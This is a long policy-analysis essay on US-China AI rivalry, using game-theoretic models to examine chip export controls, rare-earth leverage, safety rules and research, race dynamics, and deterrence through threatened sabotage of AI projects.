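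Together the two studies suggest that export controls reduce trade beyond what they prohibit, because suppliers also pull back from customers they could lawfully serve. This strengthens the first effect by denying China more technology, and the second by leaving more of the market to Chinese suppliers. Neither study isolates the effects of the rules from 2022 onward or shows how much Chinese chip investment would have happened without controls.

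The H200 offers a rough test of that last question, because the United States relaxed its control on the chip and Beijing could have relaxed in turn. If China sought self-reliance purely because it was denied chips, imports should have recovered, but Beijing rationed them. CNA cites a report in The Information that officials were prepared to approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, for training models, and wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference (running trained models).

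That could mean that Beijing would have protected its chip-makers whatever Washington did. It could also mean that Chinese officials had learned from four years of changing rules not to rely on a supply that Washington could withdraw, and that the November rule gave them another reason not to. In either case, the response does not shrink in step with the threat, as the linear example assumes it would, because a government that has paid for factories in response to a threat does not close them when the threat eases.

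### Whether controls use up trust

The third effect is the hardest to measure. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that the November rule might affect the two governments' first dialogue on AI safety. It was released three days before Xi Jinping received Trump in Shenzhen, and China's commerce ministry said the rule went against understandings between the two leaders.

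Yet Beijing has so far kept the two subjects separate. In October 2026 the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. China's commerce ministry condemned the order and, in the same statement, urged Washington to make good use of the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Head Topics reports that after the Shenzhen meeting, China called for closer coordination on AI safety and did not mention chips.

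Controls haven't stopped Chinese officials from talking, but that doesn't show what they would agree to. A safety agreement would require China to reveal information about its most capable systems to a government that is openly trying to hold those systems back. Chinese leaders might suspect that an agreed slowdown was another way to preserve the American lead, and in a stag hunt such doubts can be enough to prevent restraint.

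In principle, Washington could also loosen its chip controls in return for inspections or limits on AI training. So far it has mostly used the controls in trade negotiations. In November 2025, after talks with China, it suspended a rule that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). Washington can't offer a concession it has already made for trade again in return for restraint in AI.

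### Does denial buy safety?

Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for export controls on safety grounds in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He wrote that denying chips to autocracies gives democracies a buffer that they can use to build powerful AI more carefully while staying ahead. Domestic rules would then keep American companies from racing each other.

The models in the last section partly support his argument, since a larger lead gives the leading state more room for caution. Chips are also a practical target for pressure because, unlike ideas, they are physical products that only a few companies can make.

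The models assume that the leader acts in its own best interest with full knowledge of the danger, but they do not show whether a real government would use its lead this way. As the last section described, officials in Washington could not say how large a lead would be enough to slow down. If the leader never uses its lead to slow down, the lead makes one country stronger without making the technology safer. Amodei's answer is domestic regulation, so his argument for controls depends on the prospects for American safety rules. His company, Anthropic, also competes with the Chinese companies that the controls hold back.

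The opponents' best argument is that the controls help fund a Chinese supply chain that the United States will not be able to influence. If China keeps depending on Nvidia, the United States can slow it later, when AI systems are more dangerous and the need is greater. Once China has its own chips, the United States loses that option, along with a possible means of checking what the chips are used for. On this view, Washington is weakening its strongest source of leverage by using it early, on ordinary commercial models. Kessler made a milder version of this case for the H200, saying that controlled sales would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem".

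Supporters of controls reply that China began trying to make its own chips long before 2022. It created a national chip fund in 2014 and launched its Made in China 2025 plan a year later. Beijing's refusal to import the H200 in quantity also suggests that selling China more American chips would not have kept it dependent on them. If China was moving toward self-reliance anyway, the controls have brought the United States some short-term benefit with little long-term harm.

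That reply is a strong argument against the idea that selling chips today would stop the Chinese effort. It is weaker against the claim that denying China chips has accelerated that effort, because a government can want an industry for years and fail to build one until companies have no better option. The reply also does not address the trust argument. The case for controls is strongest if powerful AI is close, equipment controls hold, and the United States would use its lead to be careful, though this last condition has the least evidence behind it. People who support controls because they expect AGI within a few years hold a position consistent with the first condition.

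Trump suggested a middle course in November, telling Fox News that China might be allowed to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics. That would keep China a fixed distance behind, while Chinese chipmakers would still face a better foreign competitor in their home market. But the plan would work only if Beijing let the chips in, and the H200s in Hong Kong suggest that it might not.

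### Rare earths as the mirror case

China has similar leverage over the United States. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals needed for the strong magnets in cars, missiles and factory machinery. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Some carmakers outside China ran short of magnets within weeks.

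A US Entity List rule took effect on 29 September 2025. Ten days later, China announced much wider controls, which covered some foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened a further 100% tariff. After he met Xi at the end of October, China suspended its new controls for a year and the United States suspended the Entity List rule. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the broader trade truce now runs until 10 January 2027.

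So mutual dependence did restrain both governments, at least once each had shown what it could do. But both have been trying to escape it. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. China uses the same remedy for chips, giving domestic producers a market while they are still uncompetitive. The Straits Times reports that in November 2026 Trump promoted deals with India, Australia and Japan to reduce reliance on "any single foreign supplier" of critical minerals.

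China's 2010 cut in rare-earth exports suggests how long buyers take to adapt to export restrictions. Prices rose sharply. Alfaro, Fadinger, Schymik and colleagues found in *Industrial and Trade Policy in Supply Chains* (2025) that the cut led to more innovation outside China in industries that use a lot of rare earths, and that those industries' exports grew. Japan invested in other suppliers and reduced the share of its rare earths that came from China from about 90% to around 60% over the following decade, which still left it heavily dependent on China.

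The two kinds of dependence may not end at the same time. Refining rare earths is dirty and unprofitable but well understood, while only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and nobody has managed to copy them. If the United States finds other sources of magnets before China can make competitive chips, Washington will have less reason to hold back, and Beijing will have reason to use its rare-earth controls before they become less effective. The reverse would be true if Chinese chipmakers caught up first.

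Dependence also didn't prevent the November 2026 rule, which Washington issued while the truce was in force and China still controlled most of the world's rare earths. American officials may have judged that Beijing valued the truce too much to retaliate, or they may have worried more about criticism in Congress. If China responds by restricting rare earths again, it will hurt American industry in the short run and give the United States another reason to pay for its own mines and refineries.

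## Deregulation, safety rules and safety research

Amodei's argument for chip controls depends on the assumption that American safety rules would make companies use a technical lead to proceed more cautiously. A standard objection in Washington is that such rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up. Americans' beliefs about China's domestic policy therefore influence which rules American companies face.

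### China in American plans, America in Chinese ones

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) opens by declaring the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", as Asia Times quotes it. The plan treats deregulation as a way to win that race, saying that the private sector "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" if America is to keep its lead. It tells federal agencies to look for rules that hinder AI, and to consider how heavily a US state regulates AI before sending it money. It also directs diplomats to counter Chinese influence in bodies such as the United Nations, and the Commerce Department to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

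The plan left states free to pass "prudent laws", but in December 2025 Trump went further. *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* (Lautier) reports that he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws such as California's in court, and asked David Sacks to prepare a single federal law to replace them. By November 2026, after Democratic gains in the midterm elections, he had softened his tone but kept the same condition. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (bdnews24, 2026) reports that he didn't mind guardrails so long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China.

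Chinese plans refer to the United States less directly. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Beijing released three days after the American plan, proposes international cooperation on standards and safety and names no rival. The AI Plus programme followed in August 2025 and aims to spread AI through industry, public services and government. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, quotes the programme's description of AI as "a new focus of international competition", but China's 2017 AI plan already used that phrase, so the wording is not a reply to Trump.

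China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 is blunter, although its chapters on the country's international position and on AI do not mention the United States. Some passages are hard to read as being about any other country. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, states that "hegemony and power politics pose greater threats" and that rivalry between major countries is more intense than ever. The plan promises "unconventional measures" for breakthroughs in chips and other technologies that China depends on others for. Chinese officials criticise Washington openly in the press. Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026) reports the foreign ministry's response to American accusations that Chinese companies had taken intellectual property from AI laboratories.

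Washington cites rivalry with China as a reason to have fewer rules at home. Beijing's five-year plan cites a hostile world as a reason for self-reliance, but also calls for stronger algorithm registration and security assessment. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in Caixin, describes the plan's tone on AI as "remarkably subdued". There is therefore good evidence that fear of China pushes American policy towards deregulation, but little in these plans to show that fear of the United States does the same to Chinese policy.

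In international rule-making, the two governments' efforts may be substitutes, with one doing more when the other does less. Werbach expects China's influence in international organisations to grow as the Trump administration dismisses global AI governance, though he says the organisations may matter less. China's five-year plan proposes a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China would find harder to lead if Washington were competing for the role.

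### Whether China has no guardrails

In the same November interview, Trump said that "China has no guardrails, by the way", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. This is false as a description of Chinese law. Interim measures in force since August 2023 require companies to keep the output of generative AI they offer to the Chinese public in line with "core socialist values". A service that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Werbach judges that China has been more aggressive than the United States in adopting AI laws. No US federal law requires an American company to pass a similar assessment before it releases a chatbot.

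A narrower version of the claim is easier to defend. The 2023 measures do not apply to models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China, so they restrict what chatbots may say much more than how fast companies may build powerful systems. An American official worried about losing a race to superintelligence could know the algorithm registry well and still see nothing in it that slows China down. However, the five-year plan calls for risk management over the whole life of an AI system, which might eventually cover development too.

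But Washington does not limit the speed of development either. In September 2026 six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord contains no penalties and sets no limit on speed. China has more guardrails in the sense of rules that companies must satisfy before they reach the public, but neither country has binding limits on how fast companies may advance.

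The interviewer, Ross Douthat, objected that Beijing has the guardrails of a totalitarian state. Trump answered that whatever Xi says is law there. That is a better argument than his original claim, because a government that can waive its own rules overnight gives a rival little assurance by adopting them. American rules may be harder to reverse quietly, since courts, Congress and the press can object. This raises the question of how Beijing could make a commitment credible, but it doesn't show that Chinese companies face no restrictions today.

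### Why Beijing refused a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed. Two days later, the Chinese foreign ministry rejected the idea. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) quotes spokesperson Guo Jiakun as saying "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" serve no one's interest. An editorial in the state-backed Global Times, quoted in Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, was harsher, accusing Amodei of trying to curb China's AI development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

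The editorial had some basis for its suspicion, because Amodei had also argued that the United States should keep its lead and tighten chip controls, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. A Chinese reader could easily conclude that he was asking China to accept a slower race from a worse starting position.

Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and suggested that those spreading them were helping people who wanted to stop AI, who "could also be China". Each side therefore suspected that the same proposal would serve the other, and at least one of them must have been wrong to see it as a trick.

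Beijing acknowledges the danger despite its refusal. Mint, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that China's cyberspace regulator had updated its AI safety framework, which stresses the need to watch for AI advancing beyond human control. Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори* adds that Chinese leaders separate regulation at home from competition abroad, accepting strict rules in the first and resisting outside limits in the second. That would explain how Beijing can regulate chatbots closely and still refuse to slow down, and it means that strict Chinese rules are poor evidence that China would accept a joint limit.

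### When one country's safety rules make the other's cheaper

Safety rules are strategic complements if a country gains more from adopting a rule, compared with not adopting it, when its rival adopts the rule too. If a rule slows development, a country that adopts it loses less ground when its rival does the same. This alone doesn't show that the rules are complements, because it leaves out how the country would do without the rule.

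Suppose the United States is seven months ahead, a safety rule delays whichever country adopts it by three months, and the rule is worth 3 to that country in fewer accidents and scams at home. Each of the first six months of the American lead is worth 2 to the United States, and each additional month is worth 0.5. China loses whatever the United States gains from its lead.

If China has no such rule, adopting one cuts the United States' lead from seven months to four. The United States then loses 4.5, which is more than the rule is worth. If China has the rule, adopting it cuts the American lead from ten months to seven, a loss of only 1.5, so the United States adopts it too. The effect is reversed for China. The rule is worthwhile for China when the United States has none, because falling from seven months behind to ten loses it only 1.5. But if an American rule has already narrowed the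 gap to four months, a Chinese rule would widen it to seven again, and those are the months that matter most.

The last column of the table adds a shared danger that disappears only if both countries adopt the rule. Removing it is worth 4 to each country.

| Gain from adopting the rule | Counting only the lead and domestic benefit | Adding the shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| United States, if China has no rule | −1.5 | −1.5 |
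| United States, if China has the rule | +1.5 | +5.5 |
| China, if the United States has no rule | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| China, if the United States has the rule | −1.5 | +2.5 |

In the first column, the rule is a complement for the United States and a substitute for China because the fifth to seventh months of the lead are worth more than the eighth to tenth. If the later three months were worth more, the rule would be a substitute for the United States and a complement for China. If the two periods were worth the same, it would be neither for either country. No choice of values makes the rule a complement for both, because when one country's gain in the lead is exactly the other's loss, anything that makes matching more attractive to one makes it less attractive to the other. Safety rules can be complements for both countries only if each country's choice also affects the other in some way besides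 changing the lead.

Shared risk is the most important such connection, and it also made racing a complement in RAND's model. An American rule protects Americans less if a Chinese system can cause the same catastrophe, and it protects them more once China has a similar rule. Domestic politics is another connection, because a Chinese limit on dangerous development would weaken the objection that American rules only help China. American legislators might then pass rules they already wanted for other reasons.

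Both effects depend on the kind of rule. A requirement that chatbots follow the party line does not reduce the danger of losing control of a powerful system, so it gives the United States no reason to be more careful. The political effect also depends on Americans knowing what China's rules are. If the president believes China has none, new Chinese rules will not change his calculation until someone convinces him they exist.

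### Why safety research invites free-riding

Research on how to make AI safe differs from a safety rule because another country can use the results without paying for them. Suppose that each state wants 10 units of usable safety research and can use half of what its rival does. If s1 and s2 are the amounts the two states supply, then

s1 = 10 − 0.5·s2

s2 = 10 − 0.5·s1

Each state supplies 6.67 units of research and gets the other 3.33 from its rival. If the first state raises its effort by 3, to 9.67, the second needs 5.17 units of its own and cuts its effort by 1.5. The two states' research efforts are therefore strategic substitutes, with a slope of −0.5: each extra unit from one state reduces the other's effort by half a unit.

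Some of this saving is useful because it keeps two countries from paying for the same discovery. But each state ignores the value of its research to its rival, so both would gain from agreeing to do somewhat more research.

Free-riding is also a much milder problem than losing a race. If the first state adds 3 units of safety research and the second cuts 1.5, the world gains 1.5. A government can fund safety research without knowing what its rival will do, but it may need a good deal of assurance about its rival before slowing its own companies.

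The two governments already fund some of the same work. The US plan proposes a Defense Department programme on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output, and China's five-year plan lists interpretability among its research priorities. The US motive is partly military, since the federal government says unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. Because a state gains more than safety from this research, it has a reason to fund the work even if others benefit too.

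It also gives the state a reason to keep the results secret, because research that makes American weapons reliable could also make Chinese ones reliable. If secrecy reduced the share of the other's research that each state could use from half to a tenth, each would supply 9.09 units, and if one then supplied 3 more, the other would cut only 0.3. The states would free-ride less, but they would spend much more to reach the same level of safety.

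The US plan objects to adversaries "free-riding on our innovation and investment", but free-riding on safety research may help the United States. If an accident in a Chinese laboratory could harm Americans, the United States benefits when Chinese researchers use its safety methods, provided the methods do not also make Chinese systems much more capable.

### What would turn research into a complement

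One state's safety research can lead its rival to do more research, instead of free-riding, if the results make further research more productive. Suppose a project would cost a state $4 million and produce safety worth $3 million to it, so the state does not start it. Its rival then publishes a tool for inspecting models that doubles what the project can achieve. The project would now produce safety worth $6 million, so the state goes ahead.

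The equations above leave this possibility out because each state wants exactly 10 units, so better tools would only let it reach that target with less work. Whether safety research is a complement therefore depends partly on how much safety governments would want if it became easier to achieve, and on whether one discovery in the field still makes several others possible. That may well be true of interpretability, but nobody has measured the effect on government spending.

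Contributions to a joint project can also be strategic complements. Suppose a shared testing centre costs each state 3 and is worth 5 to each, but can't operate unless both pay. If both pay, each gains 2, but a state that pays alone loses 3. This is a stag hunt, so each state needs some trust that the other will pay, but it risks little compared with what it would risk by halting AI development.

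Werbach suggests that the two countries cooperate on methods for testing AI systems. Both have experience with such tests, and the work would be largely technical. He sees a limit to this cooperation because many dangerous abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws, have military or intelligence value, and neither government is likely to give them up. With a common test for those abilities, each side would learn what the other's systems can do, which some officials would consider a benefit and others a leak.

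According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a race would divert time and money from safety research and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it. Safety research also uses chips and skilled people that could speed up development, so a state that feels pressed for time has to choose between safety research and speed.

### How competitors divide resources between speed and safety

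*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety lowers the risk of what they call "doom", but it makes a firm slower to reach AGI and less likely to get there first.

The main result is that fragmentation makes an industry more dangerous even if its total resources stay the same. When those resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

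Firms in the model expect to benefit from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though they expect a loss. In UChicago Harris (2026), the university's account of the paper, Dziuda explains that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it joined the race, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on which side of the cutoff the market is on. In a market with few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms can put more into both safety and speed. Cutting every firm's access to computing power could then raise the risk. This result doesn't settle the argument over chip controls, which restrict one competitor and leave the other alone.

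Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes gain from committing to a slower, safer approach, because its rivals should slow down in response. In that case caution is a strategic complement. Gan is less optimistic. In his model, when one of three laboratories adopts the pace that would be best for all of them, the others slow down too, but only part of the way. Different assumptions about the prize can weaken or remove that response.

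Gan's model also suggests that money for safety research may be a poor substitute for time. He studies the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring each laboratory to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, instead of 5%, lowers the risk to about 54%. A common limit on the share of computing power each puts into research stretches the period to 69 months and lowers the risk to about 4%.

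These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and he assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs only time, not dedicated computing power. Someone who thinks researchers learn little about safety until powerful systems exist would expect much less from the extra 51 months.

### From firms to states

The explanation for racing at a loss is the easiest to apply to states. A firm can leave the market and a state can abandon its AGI programme, but neither can escape a global catastrophe that someone else causes. But the incentive to keep racing should be weaker with two states than with many firms, because a state that withdraws leaves only one rival racing, whereas a firm that withdraws from a field of ten leaves nine. Whether two is below the critical size depends on how each government weighs winning against catastrophe.

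The fragmentation result is harder to apply to states because it holds the industry's total resources fixed, while a frightened government can raise taxes, borrow, or take engineers and electricity from other uses. A race between states could therefore increase both speed and spending on safety, and the effect on risk is unclear. Each state may also contain competing firms. The United States could reduce fragmentation at home by merging projects, but Beijing might see a single national project as the start of a sprint.

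The biggest difference between rival firms and rival states is that firms have a government above them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public project as ways to make the race between firms safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which also finds conditions in which firms race despite expected losses, finds in its model that well-designed liability can deter unsafe deployment even when the worst outcome is extinction. The US could impose liability on OpenAI, and China could impose it on DeepSeek, but no court can make either government pay for an accident that harms the other country.

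A public project designed for caution would not need such authority. According to the University of Chicago's account, such a project could give the world a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful. But a rival state would have to believe that the project was cautious, and a government laboratory with many chips and tight security would look much the same from abroad whether its purpose was to be careful or to win.

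## Military uses, sabotage and the risk of crisis

A government that can't tell whether a rival's AI project is a cautious one or a bid to win may consider stopping it by force. The temptation depends on the military balance between the two states, and AI is changing that balance too.

Strategic stability has two parts. Crisis stability means that neither state has a strong incentive to strike first, and arms-race stability means that neither has a strong incentive to start a build-up. Two states can have one without the other. For example, if both hide their missiles in submarines, neither gains by striking first, but they may still keep building missiles to outdo each other.

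Joint racing is an equilibrium in RAND's stag hunt, which makes the race likely to continue but doesn't make it safe. Two states can race for years, neither wanting to change its policy, while the weapons they build make a surprise attack increasingly rewarding.

### A game of challenges and concessions

In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2020) ask which military conditions make aggression a strategic complement. Their earlier models took the payoffs as given, but here they derive them from the losses a war would cause and how much a state gains by moving first.

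Two states each hold half of a disputed territory. Each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to challenge by irrevocably ordering its forces to occupy more than its half. If neither challenges, nothing changes. If both challenge, they fight, and each has an even chance of taking everything. If only one challenges, the other can concede or fight, and the challenger's chance of winning a fight rises by θ, the military advantage of moving first. A lone challenger therefore demands the most its rival will give up without a fight.

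War reduces each state's payoff by φ. A state that challenges also incurs a penalty, such as sanctions, and each state knows only its own penalty. Suppose a state would lose 6 if its rival took its half but gain only 2 by taking the rival's half. The table shows a state's gain from challenging before subtracting this penalty.

| | War costs 1, no advantage in moving first | War costs 1, first mover wins 90% of wars | War costs 3, first mover wins 90% of wars |
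|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the territory a conceding state keeps | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Gain if the rival also challenges | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Gain if the rival holds back | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Challenges are | Substitutes | Complements | Substitutes |

In the middle column, a state that waits while its rival challenges gives up its whole half and loses 6, because fighting back with a 10% chance of winning would be slightly worse. If it also challenges, it gets an even war with an expected value of −3, which is 3 better than waiting. A state whose penalty for challenging is 2.5 will challenge only if it expects its rival to do so. If the loss from war itself is 3, an even war has an expected value of −5, and the gain from challenging when the rival also challenges falls to 1. A state whose penalty is 1.5 then challenges only if it expects its rival to hold back.

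Challenges are complements, in other words, when war is cheap and moving first brings a large advantage, and substitutes otherwise. Let v be the value of a unit of a state's own territory, g the value of a unit of the rival's, and η the share that a conceding state keeps. For two identical states the condition for complements is

φ < (v − g)(¼ − η)

In the table, v is 12 and g is 4. The advantage of moving first affects η, because a state that would probably lose a war keeps less when challenged.

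The condition fails whenever g is as large as v. Baliga and Sjöström show that challenges are always substitutes if states value the territory as an indivisible prize, because winning the rest matters at least as much as keeping what they have. Some people describe superintelligence as this kind of prize. If they are right, the contest looks more like chicken than they usually suggest, and firmness is more likely to make a rival back down than to provoke it.

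Making war more damaging can also make it more likely. Both states become more reluctant to fight, so a state that challenges alone can demand more. Suppose the first mover wins 75% of wars and each state's burden from challenging is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 5. The chance that both challenge, which means war, is 11% if the damage from war is 0.5, 16% if it is 2, and 9% if it is 3.5. Above 2, a challenged state already concedes everything, so raising the damage further only deters challenges. Baliga and Sjöström see an example of greater potential damage encouraging challenges in the Cold War, when Khrushchev backed the Cuban revolution, apparently convinced that the United States would not risk a major war over it.

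In the model, as a weaker state gains military strength, it becomes more inclined to challenge its stronger rival, and the rival becomes less inclined to challenge it. If the two were equally inclined to challenge at the start, the first effect is larger and war becomes more likely. Once the rising state is strong enough, its rival mostly concedes, and the risk of war falls again.

All of this assumes that a state can avoid war by conceding. A state can concede to a rival that has announced it will build superintelligence, but not to one that has just disabled its military communications. Baliga and Sjöström note that if states feared surprise attacks that lead automatically to war, the prospect of very damaging conflict together with a large first-mover advantage could make aggressive actions strategic complements. Schelling's armed householder and burglar are in that position.

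### What AI does to the costs and gains of conflict

Cyber sabotage costs little compared with war, and it often favours whoever acts first. An attack that relies on an unknown software flaw reveals the flaw, which the defender then repairs, so *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, an analysis of attacks on AI projects, describes such attacks as mostly one-shot weapons. A state that holds one has some reason to use it before the rival finds the flaw. Baliga and Sjöström's challenges become complements under these conditions, when costs are low and acting first brings an advantage.

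Nuclear war would still be ruinous for both sides, so governments have a strong reason to back down as long as each can retaliate. AI could weaken that reason if it made nuclear forces vulnerable, which Aschenbrenner expects and IAPS doubts. For instance, it might let a state build a thousand interceptors for every incoming missile.

AI could strengthen the incentive to strike first even if retaliation remained possible. In Schelling's example, if AI raised the value of a successful surprise attack from 0.5 to 0.9, a state would strike first once the chance of being attacked reached 17%, rather than 50%.

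Missile defence could also change which policy works. Baliga and Sjöström point out that a large cut in the cost of war can turn challenges from substitutes into complements, so that reassurance works better than toughness. Governments may not notice the change. Before the First World War, German and British leaders believed that attackers had the advantage, but trench warfare had given it to defenders. Those leaders had recent wars to study, whereas governments today have little experience of war between great powers armed with advanced AI.

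Speed matters because war begins in the model when both states commit themselves before either sees what the other has done, and faster decisions leave less time to look. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A system that responded within seconds would leave no time for such a judgement. The American and Chinese governments have said that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but human control over those decisions does not slow the cyber operations that might push leaders towards one.

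AI could also make misjudgement less likely. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper drawing on interviews with senior national security leaders, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) write that AI may either enhance or threaten states' ability to understand a changing situation. Better intelligence could show a frightened government that no attack is coming, but it could also reveal where the rival's missiles are.

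### Deterring a bid for dominance by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that the threat of sabotage can keep any state from trying to dominate the others through AI. A state close to superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it keeps or loses control of the system. As IAPS summarises the argument, rivals will therefore stop it with cyberattacks on its data centres or even physical strikes on its computing and energy infrastructure.

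Hendrycks and his co-authors call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that expects rivals to wreck its project has little reason to race ahead. Development would then continue more slowly, on terms that the rivals could tolerate.

The standoff can be modeled as a game of chicken. In each cell below, the first number is the leading state's payoff and the second is its rival's. If the leader stops in response to a firm threat, it also has to accept some inspection, which lowers its payoff by 1 and raises the rival's by 1.

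| | Rival is ready to attack | Rival gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader presses on** | −6, −6 | 4, −4 |
| **Leader stops** | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The leader wants to stop if the rival will attack and to press on if it won't. The rival wants to stand firm if the leader will stop, but once the leader has pressed on, the rival loses 4 by giving way and 6 by attacking. Each side gains less from standing firm when the other does too, so the actions are strategic substitutes. The leader stops only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 44%.

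The threat becomes credible if the rival expects to lose 8 instead of 4 from the leader's dominance, because attacking would then harm it less than accepting that dominance. The first claim in IAPS's restatement is accordingly that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If Chinese leaders see AI mainly as an economic tool, they do not expect this, and deterrence would be weak today. It might strengthen quickly if they changed their minds, perhaps before American officials noticed.

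*Against racing to AGI* argues that deterrence has an advantage over racing because rivals who try to hold each other back both slow down instead of speeding up. According to the paper, deterrence is most useful if there is strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage is imminent, but it is implausible that threats could stop AI progress permanently.

### How much time an attack would buy

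*Can the U.S. and China deny AI* tries to estimate how much later a superintelligence would arrive if an attacker destroyed part of a country's computing power. Its model projects how much computing power each country will have and how quickly that power improves AI software.

Destroying 50% to 90% of a country's existing computing power delays superintelligence very little, because on current trends the country adds more computing power each year than it did the year before. Attacking the few factories that make advanced chips causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if it happens early, because by the time there is clear evidence of dangerous AI, the defender will already have installed most of the chips it needs. Attacking data centres and factories together keeps the delay substantial for longer, and destroying 90% of all new computing power every month works best. But no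 attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years.

The defender can recover much of that time. In the model, the defender's government gives 90% of the surviving chips to the leading AI company, which stops serving customers and uses them all for research. This nearly cancels the effect of an attack on both data centres and factories. After a weaker attack, such as a blockade of Taiwan, the company could end up with more computing power than if nobody had attacked.

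These results depend on AI research speeding itself up, which lets the defender progress with fewer chips. The model also assumes that the defender keeps building at the planned rate, although investors would probably hesitate to fund facilities that might be attacked. The delay could be longer if either assumption is wrong, or if the attacker went after power supplies or other targets besides computing.

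The threat of attack in the game above is weaker if an attack would cause only a short delay. If the leader expects to rebuild, so that an attack lowers its payoff by 2 instead of 6, it stops only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 80%. The attacker would also benefit little from the delay. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* argues that after an attack, the defender would treat the attacker as an enemy, put its own projects under military control and develop the most threatening capabilities first.

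### Detection, thresholds and escalation

Deterrence also requires the rival to notice a bid for dominance in time. Large data centres are hard to hide, but a state could conceal a breakthrough in the software running inside them. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a commentary on their strategy, Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that states could use their ability to sabotage a project as leverage to demand transparency. An AI system might inspect the code and report only whether the code complied, which would protect commercial and military secrets. But a leading state that doubts the threat of sabotage has no reason to allow the inspection, so this reply works best when the threat is already credible.

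The right moment to attack is hard to define. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* lists what China would have to believe before bombing American data centres: that the United States was about to reach superintelligence, that it would use it to disempower China, and that China could bear the retaliation. China would probably not believe the first until late, when an attack would achieve less. The leading state could also advance in small steps, none of them worth a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that governments distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary AI services and set out in advance how they would escalate. This would help with obvious cases, but the leading state would also learn how far it could go.

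A threatened state can disperse and harden its data centres. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, defences that reduce the harm a state would suffer in a conflict, which they say include cybersecurity software, usually make its rival less likely to challenge. But these defences make the rival more likely to challenge if challenges are complements and the defender would otherwise have conceded everything, because the rival then fears the better-protected state more.

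The danger of escalation is the most serious objection, since both countries have nuclear weapons. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* estimates that a strike would have to hit several dozen sites. It considers a pre-emptive Chinese strike almost infeasible, because China would have more targets and less ability to reach them, and would cut its own supply of chips by attacking the factories that serve the United States. If only the United States can carry out the threat of sabotage, the threat is not mutual.

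Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend expanding cyberattack capabilities and building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They accept that some leaders might still consider bombing data centres if milder measures failed, on the grounds that letting one actor dominate or destroy the world would be worse. That may be right for a government that is sure of the danger, but one acting on ambiguous intelligence could start a war over a project that was never going to succeed.

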